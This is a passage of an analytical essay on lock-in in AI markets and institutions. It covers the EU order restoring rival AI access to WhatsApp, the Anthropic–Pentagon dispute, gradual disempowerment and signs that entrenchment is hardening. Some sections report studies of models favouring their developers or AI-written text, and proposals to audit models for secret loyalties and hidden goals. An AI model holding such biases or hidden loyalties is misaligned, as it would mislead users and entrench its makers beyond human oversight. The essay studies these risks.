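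On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. Meta must keep those terms until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If it disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Commission had issued such an interim order only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

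To issue an interim order, the Commission needs to find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, but it doesn't need to prove that the company broke the law. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), WhatsApp appears to have given Meta a dominant position in consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. The Commission also found that Meta appears to have abused that position by closing an interface that it had built for other companies and previously let them use.

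The argument about irreparable harm depends on timing. The market for AI assistants is still young enough for small companies to challenge large ones. An assistant that reaches more people early gains users and data, which help it improve and attract more users. If Meta kept its rivals out of WhatsApp for several years, a final ruling against Meta might come after they had closed or fallen too far behind. Ribera (2026), the EU's competition chief, warned in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the market "could have tipped" by then. She also said that slow action in the past may have left some dominant companies too entrenched for anyone to challenge.

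Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and objected that it would let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. Its spokesperson had earlier said that a small French bakery taking croissant orders on WhatsApp would be "picking up the tab for OpenAI", as Daily Sabah's *EU moves to force Meta Platforms to restore rival AI access* (2026) reports. Meta also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that its fees had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published on 20 October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

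The argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp is serious. ChatGPT became the most widely used chatbot through its own app and website, and anyone who wants it can still install it. The ban did more harm to small, little-known assistants. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that regulators usually have to show that access is indispensable when a company has never offered it, but can meet a lower standard when the company has withdrawn it. A platform owner who expects an interface to be hard to close once opened may therefore decide not to open it.

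Meta appealed the European Commission's interim order on WhatsApp to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, describe the appeal as a test of the Commission's rarely used power to impose such orders. One precedent favours Meta. In 2001, a court suspended an interim order against the data company IMS Health within a few months, because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and didn't think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew that order.

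In October 2026, rival AI assistants still had free access to WhatsApp in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area. They gained free access in Türkiye that month, after an order from the Turkish Competition Authority, while developers in Brazil had to pay to reach WhatsApp's users. Meta's ban remained everywhere else, because its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) allows rival assistants only where the law requires it.

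Meta went from an open interface to a written ban within months, and regulators reversed the ban in Europe within half a year of its taking effect. In the older platform cases, the first major remedy took between 7 and 20 years. But people depended on WhatsApp for messaging, not for AI. The case is therefore evidence that a company can use an existing dependence to control who gets to offer AI, but not of how much power AI developers themselves have.

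### When AI developers and online shops refuse access

AI developers have cut off rivals too. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of AI programming tools, less than a week's notice before sharply reducing its access to Claude models. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users could switch to other companies' models or pay Anthropic directly for Claude. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

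That August, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude's API. According to WIRED, Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarks and safety tests. OpenAI's terms similarly forbid using its models' output to develop competing models.

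These refusals resemble the fourth and fifth steps of hardening, but neither gave Anthropic lasting control over anybody because one step, the loss of alternatives, was missing. Windsurf could offer Google's models, and OpenAI had its own. The same refusal would matter far more if one model were years ahead of the rest and programmers had forgotten how to work without it. The company that owned the model could then use a rule against building competing products to choose who could try to catch up.

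Online shops can block AI systems that buy things for people. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser could log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said that Comet was posing as an ordinary browser, and that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision about whether to admit them. Perplexity answered that a customer's agent should have the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of wanting people to keep seeing its advertisements. In early 2026, eBay changed its terms to forbid agents that place orders without human review.

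Shops have good reasons to be careful about fraud and mistaken orders. But Amazon, which handles roughly 40% of online retail sales in the United States, also has its own shopping assistant. If people did most of their shopping through AI agents, a shop that admitted only its own agent could keep customers from comparing its prices with other shops' prices. A widely used agent could also cut some shops off from customers by leaving them out of its results. Which side had more power would depend on whether customers would sooner give up the shop or the agent.

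### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also worry about depending on AI suppliers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any such restrictions and in early 2026 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of Claude in defence work.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked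 the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's worry fits Emerson's account. An army that relies on an AI model for planning depends on the company that trains the model. If that company disapproved of a war, it could withhold updates or train the next version to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic denied having that kind of control, and said in a court filing that it couldn't switch off or alter a model already running on the military's own systems. But the army would still depend on Anthropic for later versions.

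But the dispute also shows how much power a large customer can have. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms because other companies were willing to supply it, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within a day of the break. A supplier's ability to refuse can also be a safeguard. If governments insist on AI that no outsider can influence, they remove one of the few parties able to object to how they use it, which would make it easier for officials to entrench themselves.

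### Gradual disempowerment

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and workers can strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that institutions serve human interests as well as they do because they depend on people's cooperation. People can vote and choose what to buy, and governments and companies also need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could drift away from what people want, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

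In rich countries, about half of government revenue comes from income taxes and social security contributions, most of which people pay out of their wages. A government that impoverished its workers would therefore lose much of its own revenue. If most revenue came from companies that run AI instead, the government would lose little by neglecting workers and a great deal by antagonizing the companies. In Emerson's terms, the state would depend less on its citizens, while they would depend more on the state because they would need it for an income.

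Kulveit and colleagues think changes in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another. Companies with few human workers could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules, and AI-generated media could make the results seem normal. Anyone who held back from adopting AI would lose ground to competitors. By the time people wanted to reverse the process, they might have no labor, taxes or military service left to withhold. That could begin as soft lock-in and harden once institutions that no longer needed people began to resist people's demands.

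Several critics doubt that this could happen to people who had trustworthy AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is sceptical of the whole scenario if developers can cheaply build AI that does what its users intend, because people could then ask their AI advisers whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Tom Davidson of Forethought finds it more plausible that a small group would gain power over everyone else than that humanity as a whole would lose power.

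Good advice wouldn't be enough for people with no bargaining power, though. A fired worker with an excellent AI lawyer still needs a court that will hear the case. Greenblatt's objection is strongest if people act early, while institutions still need them, or if they own enough of the AI to keep their influence.

Past experience is mixed on whether people keep political power when their government no longer depends on their work or taxes. Governments that live off oil instead of taxes are often less democratic, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Retired people are no longer needed as workers, yet they are among the most influential voters in many countries. Norway and retired people suggest that rights can outlast the dependence that helped to produce them, at least for some decades. But neither example involves a society in which hardly anybody's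 work was needed, and pensioners have children and former colleagues who expect to retire themselves and so have a reason to support them.

### Do AI systems favour their makers or one another?

AI systems could add to this drift if their advice favoured the companies that made them. *DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) used 660 prompts to test models from five developers for this favouritism and other manipulative habits. Some prompts asked a model to compare its developer's products with others, and some models favoured their own developer. The results don't show whether anyone intended this bias, since a model could also pick it up from its training text.

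Language models also tend to prefer text written by language models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and people, even when human judges considered the summaries equally good. Models better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, had models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films from their descriptions. The models chose the item with an AI-written description more often than a small group of human assistants did. If buyers relied on such models, a seller who couldn't afford AI, or didn't want to use it, would lose sales to one who used it.

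AI buyers have other biases that could help an incumbent. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, buying agents often accepted the first offer they received, so a quick reply helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as a better product. Large companies with fast systems might benefit most.

None of these experiments found AI systems acting together to exclude people. Even without any loyalty, a preference for a familiar writing style can greatly affect sales, and developers can measure that preference and train it away. The models in these studies are also much older than today's.

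Even deliberate bias would have to be extreme to entrench a company for very long. Suppose 8% of an assistant's customers would leave each year if they received neutral advice. Half would be gone after about eight years. If the assistant persuaded a quarter of the leavers to stay, losing half its customers would take 11 years. For that to take a thousand years, it would have to persuade all but one in 120 of the leavers. An adviser that people relied on for most of what they knew might manage that, but customers who still read the news or talked to users of other assistants would be harder to keep.

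### Lock-in escape velocity

A company or government that gained such power could try to reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity by using each secure period to prepare a longer one. In the example from Forethought's essay, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40. The scope of the lock-in can grow too. A group might first protect only its own position and later make particular laws permanent, or the world might agree on a few minimal moral rules that gradually become more restrictive.

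MacAskill doesn't put probabilities on this, but simple assumptions show how much the details matter. In the table, the first period lasts ten years and has a 10% risk of failure.

| Later periods | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length, same risk | 1 in 38,000 | practically zero | zero |
| Each 10% longer, same risk | 6% | 1 in 27,000 | zero |
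| Each twice as long, same risk | 48% | 17% | zero |
| Each twice as long, with half the risk | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to about 1.3 million years. With a 90% chance of surviving each period, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^17, or about 17%. If every period lasted ten years, a million years would take 100,000 periods.

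Even the doubling schedule eventually fails if the risk stays at 10% in every period, because the risks keep adding up. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, the sum of the risks (10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on) never exceeds 20%, and the chance of surviving every period is about 81%.

These schedules are very hard to meet. If a period is twice as long but carries the same total risk, the risk per year must be half as large. In the doubling schedule, the yearly risk has to fall from about 1% in the first decade to about 1 in 6 million in the last period. Neither the companies nor the premodern states described earlier became safer with age like that.

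Small mistakes in the risk estimates also matter, and the rulers can't check the estimates in advance, because 20 quiet years are little evidence about the next 40. If the true risk is 20% per period instead of 10%, the chance of lasting a million years falls from 17% to 2%. Risks that the rulers can't reduce are worse still. Adding natural disasters at the rate mentioned earlier, 1 in 10,000 per century, lowers the 17% to 6% and the 81% to 30%. Because that risk never shrinks, no schedule gives any chance of lasting forever.

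An AI company would find such a schedule especially hard to follow. It could spend today's profits on exclusive contracts and computing power to secure the next few years, but new inventions, courts or its own customers could end its dominance before the first doubling was complete. A government that controls AI-run police and armies has a better chance, particularly if it has no foreign rivals and can entrust its constitution to AI, but it would be using hard lock-in from the start.

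MacAskill expects people in power to try to block alternatives. Whatever they value, staying in power helps them protect it, and leaving the future open may seem reckless if a fascist movement could take over later. An AI boom would add to the temptation, because surveillance that kept dangerous new weapons out of people's hands would also protect the government. But the founders of a regime would need successors or AI systems that kept pursuing the same goals in every period, and rivals would have the same reasons to try to stop them.

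Soft lock-in could follow a similar schedule without a planner if the benefits of staying kept growing faster than the alternatives improved. In the earlier model, where this happened, an incumbent had a seven in eight chance of never being displaced. But without a planner, nobody would be responsible for noticing new threats, so the yearly risk would fall only if ordinary use happened to reduce it.

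In the most durable schedule in the table, more than half of the risk of failure falls in the first ten years. A regime that survived those years would have a 90% chance of lasting forever, up from 81% at the start. Opponents therefore have their best chance early, when the arrangement looks temporary and fewer people see a reason to resist it. MacAskill suggests that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent lock-in.

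## What signs would show that soft lock-in is hardening?

Hardening is easiest to reverse early, so it helps to recognise it before it is complete. Lock-in is still soft if nobody would stop people from switching once somebody offered a better alternative and paid everyone's switching costs.

Suppose a parent in the school class installs the better app on every family's phone and copies the old messages across. If the class switches, or stays because the families like the old app, the lock-in was soft. But if the old app's owner blocks the copying, the lock-in is hard.

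The owner may also control the switching cost. A $5 fee for exporting messages is an ordinary switching cost, which the helpful parent could pay. If the owner hears of the plan and raises the fee to $500, it works like a ban. The European Commission took a similar view of Meta's fees for rival AI assistants on WhatsApp.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital platforms, relies on a related idea, contestability. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) defines it as companies' ability to overcome barriers to entry and expansion and challenge dominant platforms on the merits of their products. Contestability is slightly broader than the test for hardening, because habits and costs that nobody enforces can also make a market hard to contest.

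People can run the test on a small scale, for example by moving one hospital department to another supplier. But an owner who tolerates a small departure may still block a large one. Facebook let other apps use its friend lists for years before it cut off Vine. So observers also need to look for signs that an owner is becoming more able or more willing to block alternatives.

### Six signs and their false alarms

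| Sign | How to measure it | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| An owner withdraws access soon after a rival appears | Compare the dates of changes to terms, prices and interfaces with the dates of rival launches | A real security, privacy or cost problem |
| Switching costs rise but quality doesn't | Get a price for the same move every year | Customers have stored more data or built more on the system |
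| Fewer customers use several suppliers at once | Ask customers how they divide their spending, and whether their second supplier could take over | One supplier has become much better |
| People lose the skills or records they would need without the system | Switch it off for a day and see how much work gets done | Nobody needs the old skill any more |
| A company or AI system gains a say over the rules, purchases or audits that govern it | Count its seats, votes and decisions, and check who can overrule it | Officials need technical advice |
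| Contracts or laws remove the power to revise | Record how long they last, how people can leave and what majority can change them | A long contract pays for a costly investment, or a law protects basic rights |

**Withdrawn access.** A single change of terms soon after a launch proves little, because a platform that changes its terms four times a year at random has a 28% chance of doing so within 30 days of any particular launch. The chance of this happening after five launches out of five is about 1 in 600. Anyone can archive a platform's published terms, but the emails that reveal motives usually come out only in lawsuits. It also helps to check whether the owner's own product has to obey the new restriction.

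Owners can also make alternatives harder to reach without removing them. Euronews (2026) reports that some platforms responded to the DMA by redesigning their settings so that alternatives are hard to find. Researchers could measure this by asking people to switch and counting how many succeed.

**Switching costs.** The supplier's exit fee is only part of the cost of switching. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists other costs, such as paying two providers during the move, reconnecting applications and rebuilding features that the new service lacks. Nordqvist suggests that customers try exporting their data before renewing a contract to see what is missing. If a rival would save a firm $100,000 a year, a $200,000 move pays for itself in two years, but that rises to six years if the same move later costs $600,000.

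**Use of several suppliers.** Market shares are easy to find but don't directly measure how many customers use more than one supplier. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14% (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). Those shares could be the same whether every customer split its work among all three or each used only one. Customers who used only one would be in much more trouble if it refused to serve them.

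**Skills and records.** Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI assistance, but in only 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Hospitals, schools and police forces affected by a global Microsoft outage in November 2026 could now provide more evidence by reporting how much work they managed without the missing services.

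**Influence over oversight.** The EU and the United States publish registers of lobbyists, and many governments publish their purchases. Influence is harder to see when officials use an AI system to compare bids or check accounts. If they accept 99.9% of its recommendations, the system may be very accurate, or the officials may have stopped checking. An auditor could test which is true by planting 100 bad recommendations and counting how many the officials reject.

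**Power to revise.** The Dutch competition authority has drafted a 28-question checklist for cloud contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). The V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg rates each year how well parliaments and courts constrain leaders. An unchangeable rule can sometimes help prevent lock-in. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, which makes it harder for a future government to entrench itself.

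These signs concern the power to block alternatives. Falling diversity in what people discuss with AI could be an earlier sign that they are considering fewer alternatives, though the evidence for it is still weak.

### Does recovery speed measure entrenchment?

Scientists who study lakes, fisheries and the climate have looked for general signs that a system is about to change state. One sign, called critical slowing down, is that the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* explains this using a ball that takes longer and longer to return to its resting point as the transition approaches. The ball is commonly pictured in a bowl that is getting flatter.

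In the simplest model, a disturbance shrinks at a constant rate k, so the fraction left after t months is e^(−kt). The correlation between one month's level and the next is e^(−k). If random shocks continue at the same strength, the variance of the fluctuations is proportional to 1/k.

| Recovery rate per month | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Correlation between one month and the next | Variance |
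|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 months | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 7 months | 0.90 | 5 times as large |
| 0.02 | 35 months | 0.98 | 25 times as large |

Suppose that whenever a big company takes customers from its competitors, the competitors win half of them back within two months. If this starts to take seven months, the company may be close to dominating the market. Once it is dominant, recovery time could also show whether its position is becoming more entrenched, for example if customers who leave after an outage come back sooner each time.

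But an arrangement that recovers faster won't necessarily last longer. In the model of traders who use pounds or kilos, a town returns to pounds within one period after a small disturbance, whether it has 10 traders or 100. Yet pounds last trillions of times longer in the larger town. Recovery speed depends on how steep the bowl is near the bottom, while how long the arrangement lasts depends on how hard it is to get the ball over the edge.

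*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems that recover faster from disturbances as a switch between states becomes more likely. A ball in a bowl that is getting narrower and shallower returns to the bottom sooner, but a random shock can knock it out more easily. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings also point out in *Early warning signals* (2013) that some systems slow down without a sudden change following.

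Studying only the systems that changed makes the signs look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains that a system can cross a tipping point through a run of bad luck. That run raises variance and correlation just before the change, so it looks like a warning even though the system had not become less stable. Historians who looked only at markets that became monopolies could make the same mistake.

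Societies also produce too little data. Suppose the correlation between one month's value and the next rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Researchers would need about 440 months (37 years) of data from before the rise and as much from after it to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. The arrangement would probably have changed in other ways by then.

Experiments would help measure recovery speed, but *Network resilience* (2020) notes that systematically testing recovery is impractical in most natural systems. For example, researchers could not cut a country off from its main payment system every year to see how quickly it recovers. Recoveries from accidental outages are hard to compare because the outages differ in size and people prepare better after each one. Recovery speed is therefore weaker evidence of hardening than an owner's refusal to let customers export their data.

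Research on tipping points gives a reason to act before a system changes state. *Below the Surface* (2026), which applies these ideas to science as an institution, explains that reversing a collapse can require reducing the stress on a system well below the level that caused it. For example, if a market tipped when the cost of leaving reached $500,000, cutting the cost to $400,000 might not restore competition.

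### What governments and researchers monitor

The EU's Data Act addresses some of these signs. Since September 2025, it has required cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and to using several providers at once. The European Commission's *Data Act explained* says that providers of online software must offer open interfaces and let customers export data in a common format. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for moving data out.

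The ban will make leaving cheaper, but some costs will remain. Nordqvist notes that providers can still charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and can pass on the cost of transferring data when a customer uses two clouds in parallel. Providers can therefore still charge customers who want to keep a second supplier ready.

The Data Act may change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on their position on a package that would amend it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the package as a simplification. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the European Parliament paused its negotiations because of a split in its largest party group.

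The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission act before anyone has proved that a company blocked a rival. The Commission can designate a company as a "gatekeeper" if the company has an entrenched position and its service is an important route between businesses and their customers. Lock-in and switching costs are among the factors it considers. On 8 December 2026, it designated AWS and Azure, the first cloud services under the law. They have six months to comply.

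The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites proprietary features that make it difficult for businesses to leave and large investments in AI that are reinforcing the two companies' positions. These reasons closely match the signs of dependence. The decision took just over a year, faster than the court cases against older platforms, but AWS and Azure had already been leading providers for nearly two decades. Kirkwood adds that lawmakers wrote few of the DMA's obligations with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still investigating how well they work there.

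The DMA only partly covers AI. The Commission already checks AI features inside designated services, such as search engines. ICLE, a think tank, argues in a white paper that an independent AI service falls outside the law unless it fits an existing category, such as virtual assistants. In its April 2026 review, the Commission said it would consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, but concluded that the law didn't need revising. An AI company could therefore become hard to replace before the DMA applied to it.

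Researchers have proposed broader monitoring. Kulveit and colleagues, who described gradual disempowerment, want statistics that separate AI's share of the economy from people's. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues proposed a public website to track where AI is taking over influence from humans. That same year, Davidson and colleagues at Forethought recommended that auditors check AI models for secret loyalties, hidden goals that favour a particular person or group. The first two proposals would measure growing dependence on AI, while an audit could find a secret loyalty before anyone used it to block alternatives.

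### Acting early or waiting for proof

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for regulators. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

Several weak signs together can be strong evidence. Suppose 5% of the arrangements that a regulator watches are hardening, and each sign appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others. One sign raises the chance of hardening from 5% to 17%, two raise it to 46%, and three to 77%. This assumes that the signs are independent, but one cause often produces several. For example, higher exit costs could also lead customers to stop using a second supplier.

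Whether the regulator should wait depends on how quickly it could lose the chance to act. Suppose intervening does 10 points of harm and always works while the lock-in is still reversible, whereas irreversible hardening would do 100. Suppose also that if the regulator waited, it would know for certain after a year whether the arrangement is hardening. After one sign, it should wait unless a hardening arrangement has more than a 53% chance of becoming irreversible within that year. After two signs, the threshold falls to 13%.

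If the harm would last for thousands of years, it might count as 10,000 points instead of 100. After one sign, a chance of about 0.5% would then be enough to justify acting immediately. But with stakes that high, almost any alarm could justify almost any intervention, including harmful ones. A licensing rule meant to control a dominant AI company could protect it instead if newcomers couldn't afford the licence. A government could also use the fear of lock-in to justify taking permanent control of AI.

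That is a good reason to start with measures that are relatively cheap and easy to reverse, in case the alarm is false. A hospital can preserve its alternatives by keeping a second supplier, practising working without its AI, and refusing contracts that it can't leave. Stronger interventions can have an end date, like the EU's order on WhatsApp, or a scheduled review. The Commission must review the DMA every three years, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* notes.
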